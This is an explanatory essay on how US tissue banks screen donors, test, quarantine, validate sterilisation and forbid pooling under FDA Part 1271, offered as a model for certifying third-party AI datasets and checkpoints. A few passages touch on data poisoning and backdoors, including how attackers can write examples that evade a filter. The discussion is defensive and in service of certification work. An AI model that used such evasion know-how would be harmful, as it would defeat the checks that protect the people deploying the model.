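# Tissue Bank Accreditation and Donor Screening as a Model for Certifying Third-Party Training Data and Model Weights

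## What would be certified, and how are US tissue banks regulated?

A tissue bank recovers bone, skin, heart valves and other tissue from donors, often dead ones, and prepares it for hospitals, where surgeons implant it in patients. The bank has no first-hand knowledge of the donor's life, and its tests can all miss an infection in the tissue. It decides whether to release the tissue based on interviews, medical records, an examination of the body and laboratory tests. In the United States, federal rules govern how it makes this decision.

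Organisations that build or deploy artificial intelligence face a similar decision. They take in text, images and ready-made models from outside parties without having seen how these were made, and a defect may not appear until the finished system is in use. Could the arrangements that US tissue banks work under also be used to certify datasets and models before deployment? No published proposal appears to make this comparison.

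### Data and weights from outside

Third-party data is training material that someone outside the developer's organisation wrote, collected or generated. It comes in several forms, and what the buyer cannot see differs from one form to the next.

- Licensed corpora are collections that a developer pays to use, such as a publisher's archive or a photo library. The buyer knows the seller, but the seller may have gathered the contents from thousands of contributors.
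- Contractor-written examples are sample answers, corrections or rankings that people produce for pay, often through an intermediary firm. The developer sees the text. It does not see who wrote it, or whether the writer pasted it from a chatbot.
- Web scrapes are bulk copies of public pages. A developer can run its own crawler or download a ready-made archive from a body such as the nonprofit Common Crawl. Strangers wrote the pages either way, so a scrape counts as third-party data whoever ran the crawler.
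- Synthetic data is the output of another model. Its source has a training history of its own, so a question about the data soon becomes a question about that model.

Certification would also cover third-party weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. Some developers publish checkpoints for anyone to download. Other people fine-tune these, meaning they train them further on smaller datasets, and publish the results, which others fine-tune again. A company that downloads the third model in such a chain is relying on the original checkpoint, the data used to train it and every later change. A checkpoint's lineage is the record of which models and datasets it descends from. Provenance is the broader record, for data as well as weights, of where the material came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

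A certificate, in this setting, would be a statement by someone other than the supplier that one particular dataset or checkpoint meets stated criteria.

### The law behind the tissue rules

US tissue regulation has a narrow legal basis in section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) make and enforce regulations to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The section covers tissue because material from a human body can carry infection, as FDA (2001) reasoned when it issued the first of the modern rules. Anyone who breaks these rules risks up to a year in prison and fines of up to $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organisation. Federal courts can also order a violator to stop.

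The same foundation limits what the rules cover. In finalizing the last of them, FDA (2004) removed every reference to tissue function or integrity and dropped proposed requirements whose link to infection might be too weak. The rules therefore give a surgeon some assurance that a graft won't transmit disease, but none that it will hold a spine together. A provenance certificate for a dataset would have much the same limit. It could cover the data's origin and contamination, but not whether a model trained on the data will be any good.

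The FDA announced its plan in 1997. Earlier in the decade, HIV had passed from one infected donor to several recipients, and the number of deceased tissue donors was rising fast, from an estimated 6,000 in 1994 to more than 20,000 in 1999. The FDA carried out the plan through three rules, which make up most of Part 1271 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to human cells, tissues, and cellular and tissue-based products (HCT/Ps), the FDA's term for donated human material intended for a human recipient. Whole organs and blood are excluded and have their own regulations.

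The registration rule came first, in January 2001. The agency had planned to issue all three rules together, but it issued this one early because of new worries about tissue safety and because it lacked basic information about who was in the business. The rule applies to tissue establishments, meaning any business that recovers, screens, tests, processes, stores, labels or distributes HCT/Ps, and its requirements are light. Under the current text of *Human Cells, Tissues, and Cellular and Tissue-Based Products* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, an establishment has until five days after it begins operating to register and list what it handles. An official certifies that the information is true, and the establishment renews its registration each December. The FDA learns that the business exists and where to find it, but registration does not mean the FDA has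 approved it.

The donor-eligibility rule followed in May 2004 and requires establishments to screen and test most donors for relevant communicable diseases. The current good tissue practice rule, which governs handling, came that November. The full set of rules applies to tissue recovered on or after 25 May 2005, eight years after the plan.

FDA argued that handling rules are needed because donor screening and testing, though crucial, cannot prevent disease transmission alone. A wrong label, a mix-up of test records or a dirty work area can make tissue from a sound donation dangerous. Records also matter because one donor may supply many recipients, and a bank may discover the donor's infection long after the operations. By then it may be too late to prevent the recipients' infections, but if they can be identified, they can still get treatment and protect their families.

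Some commenters on the registration proposal objected to any comprehensive scheme. One complained that it addressed potential concerns rather than actual ones, and that professional bodies' quality programmes were already sufficient. FDA replied that the new programme would replace a "confusing patchwork of requirements". AI suppliers could raise much the same objections to certification.

### From donor to hospital

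Hospitals must have written agreements with the organisations that coordinate donation. According to the CDC, the federal public-health agency, there are 57 organ procurement organisations and a larger number of tissue and eye banks. After a death, staff ask the next of kin and acquaintances about the donor's medical history and any behaviour that might have exposed the donor to disease. Laboratories test for HIV, hepatitis B and C, syphilis and other infections. A team recovers the tissue, and an establishment, often in another state, cleans, cuts, sterilises or preserves it. The tissue stays in quarantine until the bank clears it, and then goes to hospitals and clinics. If a bank later suspects that its tissue caused a serious infection, it must investigate and report to the FDA, but reporting is voluntary for the hospital that implanted the tissue.

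Tissue from one donor can reach patients in several states. Wortham, Haddad and colleagues describe such a case in *Second Nationwide Tuberculosis Outbreak Caused by Bone Allografts Containing Live Cells*. In 2023 a tissue establishment sent 50 units of a bone product containing live cells, all from one donor, to eight hospitals and five dental offices in seven states. The donor's next of kin had reported no risk factors for tuberculosis, and a genetic test of the product had come back negative, but the bone carried tuberculosis. Thirty-six patients had received it before anyone knew, and two died of the disease. The establishment still held 53 units from the same donor and could keep those from being used.

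Part 1271 mostly does not apply to the hospitals that use the tissue, because a facility that only receives and stores tissue for its own patients is exempt. Carriers that only transport tissue are also exempt. The obligations fall on the businesses that recover, test, prepare and distribute tissue. A similar rule for AI would place most duties on suppliers and intermediaries. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, would have few duties beyond choosing a supplier.

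The usual source for the scale of the tissue trade is AATB, the industry's standard-setting and accrediting body, which changed its name from the American Association of Tissue Banks to the Association for Advancing Tissue and Biologics in January 2026, according to its *News and Announcements*. In a 2025 letter to the head of Medicare, AATB counted more than 125 accredited banks, which recover tissue from more than 70,000 donors and distribute over 3.3 million grafts a year, for more than 2.5 million transplants. Wortham and colleagues, writing for the CDC, give about 58,000 donors for the same number of transplants. Either donor count implies roughly 50 grafts per donor. The donor counts probably differ because AATB updated its figure, since it gave 58,000 donors in an earlier letter to the FDA. The graft total is best read as an order of magnitude, because AATB gave the same 3.3 million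 in that letter and seems not to have updated it.

Accredited banks are a small part of what the FDA oversees. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) reports 2,374 registered establishments, with another 157 registering for the first time each year. This count is not quite comparable to the number of accredited banks, because registration is by physical location and includes businesses that only test or store, while AATB's *About the Association for Advancing Tissue and Biologics* describes its establishments as spread around the world.

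The same FDA notice estimates how long this paperwork takes. Across the whole industry, establishments spend about 2,100 hours a year registering with the agency and reporting to it, about 2.2 million hours on their own procedures and records, and another 2.4 million passing information to other parties, largely as tissue changes hands. The regulator therefore receives very little, and nearly all the work goes into files that the banks hold and that follow the tissue, which an inspector or outbreak investigator can ask for later. An estimate of the cost of a similar scheme for datasets should start from the two larger figures.

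### Sorting tissue by risk

The FDA does not put every product through the same process. It calls its approach "tiered" and "risk-based", and the sorting rule is section 1271.10 of the regulations. An HCT/P stays in the lighter tier, under section 361 alone, if it meets all four of these conditions in eCFR:

- Minimal manipulation. For structural tissue such as bone or skin, processing must not alter the original characteristics that bear on its usefulness for reconstruction, repair or replacement. For cells and nonstructural tissue, processing must leave the relevant biological characteristics as they were.
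- Homologous use. The maker must intend the product to perform the same basic function in the recipient as in the donor. The FDA judges this from labels, advertising and other signs of intent.
- No combination with another article. Water, simple salt or sugar solutions, and sterilising, preserving or storage agents are allowable, so long as they raise no new clinical safety concerns.
- No systemic effect. The product must not act on the body as a whole or depend on the metabolism of living cells for its main function. There are exceptions for tissue that goes back into the person it came from, for tissue from a first- or second-degree blood relative, and for reproductive use.

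Tissue that meets all four criteria can be sold without prior approval. If it fails any of them and no exemption applies, the FDA regulates it as a drug, a device or a biological product (a class that includes vaccines and blood products), and the maker generally has to run clinical trials. The donor-eligibility and good-tissue-practice rules, which guard against infection, still apply to these products.

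The boundary is commercially important and contested. Two California clinics extracted a cell mixture from patients' fat and put it back the same day, claiming an exemption for tissue returned to the same patient in the same surgical procedure. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in September 2024 that the mixture was an unapproved drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal, as the blood and cell-therapy association AABB reported in *SCOTUS Declines Stem Cell Case, Upholding FDA Oversight of Cell Therapies* (2025).

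The FDA did worse in March 2026. Vitti Labs, a tissue bank, makes a graft by slitting an umbilical cord lengthwise, removing the vessels and cutting up the rest. The FDA put the graft in the heavier tier because it held that the cord's only relevant characteristic was its ability to carry blood between mother and fetus, which the slit destroys. The company pointed to the cushioning quality of the jelly-like tissue inside the cord. In *Vitti Labs, LLC v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri called the agency's reading "plainly erroneous". The judge reasoned that reconstruction and repair happen in the recipient, so the relevant characteristics are those of the donor's tissue that might help a recipient. He sent the case back for the FDA to reconsider rather than placing the graft in the lighter tier himself. Neither side could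 find an earlier case on the meaning of that clause, which dates from 2001.

Agency officials also have doubts about the two tiers. At an FDA meeting in February 2025, a deputy director conceded that products do not always fit neatly into either tier (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA, industry look to revisit regulatory framework for HCT/Ps*). The AATB proposed intermediate classes. Low-risk products would go through a short notification similar to the one used for many medical devices, and medium-risk products would need one clinical trial instead of two.

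Section 1271.10 is attractive as a model for AI because applying it doesn't require detecting an infection. Its conditions concern what someone has done to the material and what it is for, and a supplier of weights could answer similar questions. These include whether the weights are an exact copy of a published checkpoint or a fine-tune, whether anyone has merged them with another model, and whether the deployer will use them for the purpose their developer documented. The first condition, minimal manipulation, is likely to cause trouble because a short fine-tuning run may shift the weights only slightly and still change how the model behaves. "Minimal" would therefore need a definition in terms of behaviour, and the umbilical cord case suggests that an argument over such a definition can lie dormant for a long time.

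The comparison is meant to test whether the rest of the structure can work for datasets and checkpoints as it does for tissue. That structure depends on some easily overlooked facts about tissue. A donor is one person, whose relatives and doctors can answer questions. Licensed tests exist for the most serious known infections. A graft remains a separate, numbered object, so a bank can withhold or trace it. Where a dataset or checkpoint lacks one of these properties, the matching part of the system has to be changed or removed.

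The FDA registers and inspects tissue establishments, and the AATB accredits them. But for tissue in the lighter regulatory tier, each graft is approved by a responsible person at the bank rather than by an outside party. Under the AI proposal, someone other than the supplier would certify individual datasets, which would provide stronger assurance than a surgeon receives with donated bone.

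## How does a tissue bank decide whether a donor is eligible?

The responsible person at the bank bases the decision on donor screening and donor testing. Screening consists of interviews, medical records and an examination of the body, while testing is laboratory work on a specimen, usually blood. Subpart C of Part 1271 requires both. Under the text in eCFR, a donor is eligible only if screening finds no risk factor for a listed infection and no clinical evidence of one, and the required tests are negative.

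Testing the donor and interviewing someone who knew them each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A test may miss an infection that the donor caught a week before death, and a widow may not know that her husband injected drugs.

### The interview, the records and the body

Screening starts with what the regulation calls the relevant medical records. These must include a current interview about the donor's medical history and a current report on the donor's body. The bank must also review any available hospital records, other laboratory results, autopsy reports and information from other sources.

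Living donors answer the interview questions themselves if they can. If the donor is dead, the bank may interview the next of kin, another relative, a member of the household, a close friend or the doctor who treated the donor. The physical assessment of a dead donor is a limited autopsy or a recent examination, made before or after death. The examiner looks for signs of infection and of risk factors, such as needle marks.

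If the review finds a single risk factor for a listed infection, the bank must declare the donor ineligible, even if the risk factor is minor and the rest of the record is good. The regulation mostly leaves open what counts as a risk factor. The FDA addresses this in guidance documents, which are only recommendations. But the duty to reject a donor with a risk factor is binding, so new guidance can change who is eligible. In January 2025, for example, the FDA proposed assessing each donor's HIV risk individually, similar to the approach introduced for blood donors in 2023 (AABB, 2025).

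Screening is weakest when nobody knew the donor was infected. Greenwald, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *The American Association of Tissue Banks tissue donor screening for Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, point out that people with latent tuberculosis have no symptoms, and that doctors often attribute the symptoms of active disease to something else. A reviewer can't diagnose a missed infection from the donor's records, and can only ask about exposure and rely on second-hand answers.

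### The laboratory tests

The bank must use tests that the FDA has licensed, approved or cleared for screening donors, and must follow the manufacturer's instructions. If a suitable test labelled for specimens taken after death is available, the bank must use it. The laboratory must be certified under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal law on medical laboratories, or meet equivalent requirements.

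For most tissue, staff must take the specimen at recovery or within seven days before or after it. For bone marrow, eggs and stem cells collected from the blood, they may take it up to 30 days before recovery. If the donor is one month old or younger, the laboratory tests the birth mother.

The list of infections depends on the tissue.

| Tissue | Screening covers | Testing covers |
|---|---|---|
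| All tissue | HIV, hepatitis B and C, syphilis, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and related brain diseases, infection risks from transplants of animal tissue | HIV types 1 and 2, hepatitis B and C, syphilis |
| Living tissue rich in white blood cells, such as blood-forming stem cells | All of the above, plus HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia | All of the above, plus HTLV types I and II and cytomegalovirus |
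| Reproductive cells and tissue | All that applies from above, plus chlamydia and gonorrhoea | All that applies from above, plus chlamydia and gonorrhoea |

Tissue banks must screen every donor for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, but there is no matching laboratory test. Banks that handle dura mater, the membrane around the brain, must also make an assessment designed to detect Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and related diseases. For other tissue, banks rely only on the donor interview, records and examination.

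A positive test nearly always rules the donor out. The exception is syphilis, where a donor can still qualify if the first test is a less specific type and a specific confirmatory test is negative. The regulation handles cytomegalovirus, a common virus, separately. The bank must test donors of tissue rich in white blood cells for it, and needs a written procedure for releasing tissue from donors who test positive.

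### When a negative result does not count

Accident victims often receive large amounts of blood and fluid before they die. This dilutes the donor's own blood and may leave too few viral proteins or antibodies for a test to detect. The regulation calls this plasma dilution. If the bank suspects enough dilution to affect the tests, it must treat the donor as ineligible even when every result is negative.

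Under the regulation, a bank must suspect plasma dilution if a donor over 12 with known or suspected blood loss received more than 2,000 millilitres of blood or colloids (protein or starch-like solutions, and blood components such as plasma) in the 48 hours before death or before staff took the specimen, whichever came first. It must also suspect dilution if such a donor received more than 2,000 millilitres of crystalloids, such as saline, in the last hour of that period. For a donor of 12 or younger, any amount of these fluids in the same periods is enough, with or without blood loss.

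The bank can test a specimen taken before the transfusion or infusion and no more than seven days before recovery. Or it can use a suitable calculation, based on the volumes given in the 48 hours before the diluted specimen was taken, to show that the dilution was too small to affect the test results.

A recently infected sperm donor may test negative because the infection has not yet reached a detectable level. When the donor is anonymous, the sperm bank must therefore quarantine the semen, take a new specimen from the donor at least six months after the donation, and repeat the tests. This works because frozen semen keeps and the donor, unlike a dead bone donor, can return to give a second specimen.

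Both rules specify in advance when a negative result is weak evidence. Dataset certifiers would need similar rules, for example for a scan that covered only a small sample of the files.

### One donor, from accident to decision

In a hypothetical case, a 46-year-old man crashes his car on Monday evening and loses a lot of blood. The hospital takes a blood sample on arrival, before giving him any fluids. Over the next 20 hours he receives 1,500 millilitres of red cells and 1,000 millilitres of plasma. He dies on Tuesday afternoon, and a team recovers bone and skin on Wednesday morning.

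The bank interviews his wife, who reports no risk factors. His hospital records and the physical assessment show no sign of infection. The blood the team took on Wednesday tests negative for HIV, hepatitis B, hepatitis C and syphilis.

The donor does not yet qualify because he was over 12, had lost blood, and received 2,500 millilitres of blood and blood components in the 48 hours before death, which is above the threshold. The bank asks the hospital for Monday's sample, taken less than seven days before recovery, and sends it to the certified laboratory. The first syphilis test is reactive, but the specific confirmatory test is negative, as are all the other results. The responsible person finds the donor eligible, and the bank records the decision with that person's name and the date.

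The bank would have to reject him if the hospital had thrown away Monday's sample and the calculation could not rule out serious dilution. It would also have to reject him if his wife had said he injected drugs the month before, whatever the laboratory found.

### Exceptions, warning labels and records

A donor's ineligibility does not always bar the tissue from use. The regulation allows several exceptions, and most of them come with a warning.

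| Situation | What the bank may do | Main label |
|---|---|---|
| The tissue goes back into the person it came from (autologous use) | Skip screening, testing and the eligibility decision | "FOR AUTOLOGOUS USE ONLY" |
| Reproductive cells come from the recipient's sexual partner | Skip the same steps | Warning about disease risk if the eligibility decision is missing |
| The donor is ineligible, but the recipient is a parent, child, sibling or other first- or second-degree blood relative | Release the tissue | Biohazard symbol and warning about disease risk |
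| The donor of reproductive cells is ineligible, but donor and recipient know each other | Release the cells | Biohazard symbol and warning about disease risk |
| The donor is ineligible, but a patient has an urgent medical need | Release the tissue | Biohazard symbol and warning about disease risk |
| The eligibility decision is unfinished, and a patient has an urgent medical need | Release the tissue, then finish the decision | "NOT EVALUATED FOR INFECTIOUS SUBSTANCES" and warning about disease risk |

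In the first two situations, the tissue also carries the "not evaluated" label unless the bank did all the usual screening and testing anyway. If an ineligible donor tested positive for a disease, the label must name it.

Urgent medical need means that no comparable tissue is available and the patient is likely to die or suffer serious harm without the tissue. The bank must document that it told the physician about the results, or about the missing steps. If the bank has not finished determining the donor's eligibility, it must list which checks are done and which are not, complete the rest during or after the operation, and tell the physician the results. A dataset certificate could also list completed and unfinished checks, so that a deployer in a hurry would know what had not been checked.

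Ordinary tissue from eligible donors also comes with records. A code on the container links it to the donor's file without giving the donor's name. The container is accompanied by a statement that the donor is eligible and a summary of the evidence. The summary must include the test results and their interpretation, confirm that the laboratory was certified or equivalent, and name the establishment that made the decision.

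The summary doesn't have to include the interview. A surgeon can see that the hepatitis C test was negative, but not who answered the questions about the donor's past or how well they knew him. Those details stay in the bank's file, which the bank must show to FDA inspectors and keep for at least ten years after the tissue is used. This protects the donor's privacy, but the hospital has to trust the bank for half of the evidence. An AI supplier that wants to keep its sources confidential might ask for the same arrangement.

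### How a new infection joins the list

The regulation names the infections in the first table, but the FDA can add others without rewriting it. A new disease or agent must meet three conditions:

- Risk of transmission. Tissue could pass it on to recipients or to people who handle the tissue, such as medical staff. It must also be common enough to affect potential donors, or someone may have released it, by accident or on purpose, in a way that puts donors at risk.
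- Severity. It could kill, threaten life or do permanent damage, or patients could need medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage.
- Available checks. Appropriate screening measures exist, or the FDA has licensed, approved or cleared a suitable donor test that banks can obtain.

The third condition keeps the list practical, since a bank can't screen for something nobody knows how to look for. It also means a deadly agent can stay off the list because no check for it exists. A list of AI contaminants built the same way would leave out any backdoor that nobody could yet screen or test for, so a certificate would give no assurance against it.

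Tuberculosis shows how the FDA applies the conditions. Two outbreaks from donated bone, in 2021 and 2023, prompted the agency to act. The FDA's draft *Recommendations to Reduce the Risk of Transmission of Mycobacterium tuberculosis (Mtb)* (2025) cites evidence of transmission through bone, heart valves and dura mater. Researchers have also found the bacterium in skin, eye tissue and reproductive tissue, though nobody has reported transmission through grafts of these. The disease is clearly severe, and an estimated 13.2 million people in the United States carry a latent infection, so it is also common enough to matter.

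The third condition is harder to meet, because the FDA has not licensed, approved or cleared any test for tuberculosis in tissue donors. The usual skin and blood tests measure a reaction by living immune cells, so they are impractical for dead donors. Genetic tests of bone have missed the bacterium. Culture is more sensitive but can take eight weeks. The agency therefore relies on screening, which is enough to satisfy the condition.

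Under the draft, a past diagnosis of tuberculosis or a past positive test would permanently exclude a donor, even after treatment. Other risk factors would only prompt further review, such as birth in or frequent travel to a country where the disease is common, time in prison or a homeless shelter, or a weakened immune system. A donor with one of these could still be eligible if nothing suggested infection.

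Until a bank has shown that its sterilisation process eliminates tuberculosis, the FDA also recommends that it culture a specimen from each donor of bone, heart valves or dura mater before processing the tissue. If the culture is positive, the bank should discard all tissue from that donor. The agency tells banks to allow for false negatives.

AATB had already set interim screening requirements for its members. Its tuberculosis working group (Greenwald and colleagues) then wrote fuller criteria, which are stricter for tissue that contains living cells. The group considered both how much risk each criterion would remove and how many donors it would exclude. The criteria are a minimum, and the group says they can't exclude every donor with tuberculosis. The donor behind the 2023 outbreak had no reported risk factors and had died of pneumonia and sepsis.

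### The dispute over sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. The FDA added it to the list through guidance in 2007 and has required screening for it since August of that year. The listing is unusual because sepsis is a syndrome that many organisms can cause.

FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Risk of Transmission of Disease Agents* (2025), also a draft, restates the agency's reasons. Tissue has transmitted various bacteria, fungi and viruses that can cause sepsis, and the condition is plainly severe. No test detects sepsis as such, but doctors can recognise it and reviewers can find it in the records. The draft also cites a study of patients at four New York hospitals in which more than 31% of the adults with sepsis had no identified pathogen. This is probably the best argument for listing the syndrome, because a bank that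 could reject donors only for named organisms would have no ground for rejecting many of these patients.

Representatives Debbie Dingell and Rich McCormick argue the opposite in a letter of 26 May 2026 to the FDA's acting commissioner (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell, 2026). They say sepsis doesn't meet the agency's own conditions, because one person can't transmit sepsis to another and the infection behind it may pose no risk to a recipient. Doctors also define sepsis in several ways, so a diagnosis in the chart might reflect a dangerous blood infection or an easily treated urinary tract infection. A donor with a dangerous infection might pass because the chart doesn't mention sepsis. The representatives want the FDA to list systemic infection instead, which they define as evidence of an active infection that has spread through the body and could be passed on.

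The letter cites an AATB study suggesting that a blanket exclusion for any prior sepsis diagnosis could cut the number of tissue donors by about 25%. The FDA's draft is narrower. It concerns sepsis or suspected sepsis from the donor's most recent hospital stay or visit, if the records do not show that it resolved. It would not exclude a healthy living donor with no recent history of sepsis. The loss under the draft could therefore be well below 25%, depending on how often hospitals record that a patient has recovered.

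The critics have the better argument about the wording of the first condition, because that condition is whether tissue can transmit the disease itself. Their replacement, systemic infection, has some of the same trouble because it is also a category and not one organism, but they handle this by including the potential for transmission in the definition. The FDA's draft already counts systemic infection as a form of sepsis, so the practical disagreement is mostly about donors whose charts mention sepsis but show no infection that could spread. AATB's own working group was less sceptical in 2024, when Greenwald and colleagues called it essential to exclude donors who met the FDA's sepsis criteria.

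A certifier of training data would have to make a similar choice. It could reject a dataset for a general sign of trouble, such as a large block of files nobody can account for, or only for an identified contaminant. The first policy would catch more unknown problems but also reject more good data.

### Guidance issued, withdrawn and reissued

The FDA first published both documents as final guidance on 7 January 2025 and gave banks four weeks to comply. On 3 February it extended the deadline to 4 May. On 5 May it announced both as drafts in the Federal Register (2025) and withdrew the final versions.

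The FDA said it revised the documents in response to comments. Some of the changes narrowed the tuberculosis screening, according to AABB's *Regulatory Update* (2025). In the January version, the FDA asked reviewers to consider whether a donor had "ever traveled" to places where the disease is common. In the May draft, it asks about frequent travel. The May draft also clears living donors who appear healthy and have no history or suspicion of infection.

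AABB's *Regulatory Update* (2026) lists both documents among those the FDA planned to finalise in 2026. The sepsis guidance was still a draft when the two representatives wrote in late May, and no final version of either document appears to have been published since. The 2007 guidance on sepsis stands until the new version is final. The position on tuberculosis is less clear, because the FDA writes in the draft both that it "has identified" the bacterium as a listed agent and that the guidance will do so once it is final. In the meantime, banks that belong to AATB have the association's criteria to follow.

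For Ebola, the FDA chose a quicker and weaker route. On 10 July 2026, during an outbreak, it published considerations rather than guidance for banks that wanted to screen donors voluntarily, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Ebola Disease Considerations for HCT/P Establishments* (2026). These banks could ask whether, in the 21 days before the tissue was recovered, the donor had been diagnosed with Ebola or suspected of having it, had been in close contact with an infected person, or had been in an affected area.

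## How do tissue banks keep contamination from entering, spreading or going untraced?

The good tissue practice rules in Subpart D of Part 1271 are meant to keep tissue from picking up or spreading infection at every step from recovery to distribution. Each business must follow the rules for the steps it performs. Sperm and egg banks in the lighter regulatory tier are exempt from nearly all of Subpart D because the FDA never finalised it for them.

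Many banks hire other businesses to recover, test or sterilise tissue. A bank must make sure beforehand that the contractor complies with the rules, and must end the contract if it finds otherwise. FDA's *Current Good Tissue Practice (CGTP) and Additional Requirements for Manufacturers* (2011), a guidance document, suggests checking a sample of the contractor's records with the hospital, coroner or laboratory they came from. An AI developer could check a data broker in much the same way.

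### Quarantine and checks on arrival

Teams often recover tissue before the laboratory has finished testing the donor. Until the decision on the donor's eligibility is complete, the bank must keep the tissue in quarantine, either in a separate, marked area or under a system such as bar codes that stops staff from releasing it. If the bank ships the tissue before then, the tissue must stay in quarantine during shipping. In the accompanying records, the bank must identify the donor by a code, state that the decision is incomplete, and warn against using the tissue yet.

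When tissue arrives at the next establishment, staff must evaluate it for microbes and inspect it for damage. They then accept, reject or quarantine it, using criteria set in advance. For bone, tendon and ligament, FDA recommends taking cultures before processing, because cleaning can remove only a limited number of microbes. If any of these cultures grows *Clostridium* or group A strep, the agency advises discarding all of that donor's bone, tendon and ligament, unless the bank has a proven method of sterilising the graft in its final package.

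A clean swab culture is fairly weak evidence that tissue is uncontaminated. According to AATB's *Microbiological Process Validation & Surveillance Program* (2016), swabs have historically shown low accuracy, sensitivity and reliability. The guidance estimates how much a swab misses by swabbing the same tissue repeatedly. In its example, four successive swabs pick up 23, 5, 0 and 0 colonies. The first swab found 23 of the 28, or 82%, so the bank would multiply later single-swab counts by 1.2. The calculation leaves out microbes that no swab picks up, so the first swab's true share could be lower.

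### Clean rooms and verified supplies

A bank must keep its facilities clean and either separate its operations or use other controls to prevent mix-ups. It must control and monitor air, temperature and humidity where they could cause contamination. It must also clean equipment on a schedule and record which tissue it made with each piece of equipment.

Staff may not use a supply or reagent, such as an antibiotic solution, until someone has verified that it meets specifications. The vendor can verify this and send a certificate of analysis. The bank must record which lot it used for each graft, so that if a lot later proves contaminated, the bank can list every graft it was used for. A developer that used one filtering tool on many datasets would need the same kind of record, including the tool's version.

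### The ban on pooling

Section 1271.220(b) forbids banks from pooling tissue from two or more donors during manufacturing, whether by placing it in contact or by mixing it in one container. The ban limits how far one donor's infection can spread. If a bank mixed bone from ten donors in one tub, a single infected donor could contaminate about 500 grafts instead of the usual 50 or so. Investigators tracing an infected patient's graft would also have to check ten donors instead of one.

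The ban on pooling has limits. A surgeon may implant bone from several donors one after another, because FDA does not count this as pooling. The rule also allows mixing cells collected from one donor at different times, though the agency discourages it. A bank that needs several donors to make up an effective dose can ask for an exemption. The UK's *General guidelines for tissue processing* are less strict, advising against pooling unless the treatment cannot work without it.

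This is the rule that AI developers would find hardest to copy, since training mixes data from many sources by design.

### When a process needs validation

Some results are easy to check. A bank that sterilises its instruments can monitor the pressure, time and temperature of every load. The regulation calls this verification, meaning evidence that a particular requirement has been met. But a bank can't fully check whether an antibiotic soak has cleaned a heart valve it plans to implant, because the most sensitive test puts the tissue in a growth medium, which makes it unusable for surgery.

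Under section 1271.230, a tissue bank must validate any process whose results later inspection and tests cannot fully verify. To validate a process, the bank must show with objective evidence that it consistently gives the required result, and someone must sign and date the approval. Any written claim that processing reduces the risk of infection, including a claim of sterility, must be based on a fully verified or validated process.

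Validation applies only to the conditions the bank has studied. AATB describes a bank that gets good results by soaking 100 grams of tissue for 30 minutes in an antibiotic at 0.1 grams per litre. The bank doesn't know what would happen with more tissue or a weaker solution, so it tests a range of each and ends with a process validated for 150 to 250 grams, 60 to 300 minutes and 0.08 to 0.12 grams per litre. If a bank later changes the antibiotic, the concentration or the soaking time, FDA expects new validation.

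Leftover antibiotic can also stop microbes from growing in laboratory tests, so a contaminated graft appears clean. AATB warns against assuming that the antibiotic will keep protecting the patient, because the body may dilute it and let the microbes multiply. The bank must show that its test neutralises any leftover antibiotic.

### Calculating how many microbes survive

Microbiologists measure killing in powers of ten. A one-log reduction leaves a tenth of the microbes alive, and a three-log reduction leaves a thousandth. The dose of heat, chemical or radiation that achieves one log is called the D-value. If killing continues at a steady rate, the expected number of survivors is

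N = N₀ × 10^(−d/D)

where N₀ is the starting number, d is the dose and D is the D-value.

The *General guidelines for tissue processing* give an example that starts with a million bacteria and aims for a one-in-a-million chance that any survive. This takes 12 D-values. With a D-value of one unit, the formula gives these figures:

| Dose | Expected survivors per graft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1,000,000 | Starting contamination |
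| 3 units | 1,000 | Easy to count in a laboratory |
| 6 units | 1 | Many grafts still contaminated |
| 9 units | 0.001 | About one graft in 1,000 contaminated |
| 12 units | 0.000001 | About one graft in 1,000,000 contaminated |

An item's sterility assurance level is the probability that a live microbe remains on it. The usual standard for sterile medical devices is one in a million. Ordinary cleaning often leaves almost no microbes on tissue before the final step, so a further millionfold (six-log) reduction may be enough to meet this standard.

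Nobody can confirm the last row by testing. US banks distribute 3.3 million grafts each year. If every graft exactly met the standard, about three would be contaminated, and finding them would mean destroying the whole supply. Banks instead count the microbes that survive low doses and extrapolate to higher ones, which works only if the killing rate stays steady. Validation studies often use the microbe known to be most resistant to the method, typically a bacterial spore. If the tissue carried a more resistant microbe, the real risk would be higher than calculated.

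A three-log reduction cuts the number of microbes to a thousandth of what it was, but it is easy to misread as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the tissue is contaminated. In AATB's example, tissue that starts with 10,000 microbes still has ten after the process, so it is still contaminated.

Reductions from separate steps may not add up either. Suppose one step achieves a three-log reduction and another achieves four. If they add, a million microbes on a graft fall to an average of 0.1. But if both steps use alcohol, they may kill mostly the same microbes. In the worst case, the total reduction would be only four logs, leaving 100 microbes. AATB therefore recommends studying the steps separately, then putting a known number of microbes on tissue and running it through the whole process.

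A certifier could test a data filter in a similar way, by planting known examples of data poisoning (material written to make a trained model misbehave) and counting how many get past. It would be harder to justify applying the result to other attacks, because an attacker can study the filter and write examples to evade it.

### Testing the dose on real grafts

*Substantiation of 25 kGy radiation sterilization dose* (Marsit, Dwejen and colleagues, 2014) describes a small validation study at a research tissue bank in Tripoli, Libya. The study tested whether 25 kilograys of gamma radiation, a common dose for tissue, would sterilise the bank's grafts of amniotic membrane. Doctors use this membrane, the inner lining of the placenta, on burns and eye injuries.

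They followed an international standard that allows routine use of 25 kilograys of radiation if batches pass a test at a much lower dose. For each of four batches, they counted the microbes on ten grafts, looked up the test dose for the average count, and gave that dose to ten more grafts. The test dose should leave about one graft in ten contaminated. A batch passes if microbes grow from no more than one of the ten.

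All four batches passed, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. One batch averaged 7.8 microbes per graft and had a planned test dose of 6.9 kilograys. The measured doses were slightly lower, between 6.15 and 6.58, and still nothing grew. In another batch, one of the ten grafts grew microbes. The planned dose for that batch was 6.1 kilograys, but measured doses ran as high as 7.32, which would have made the test easier to pass.

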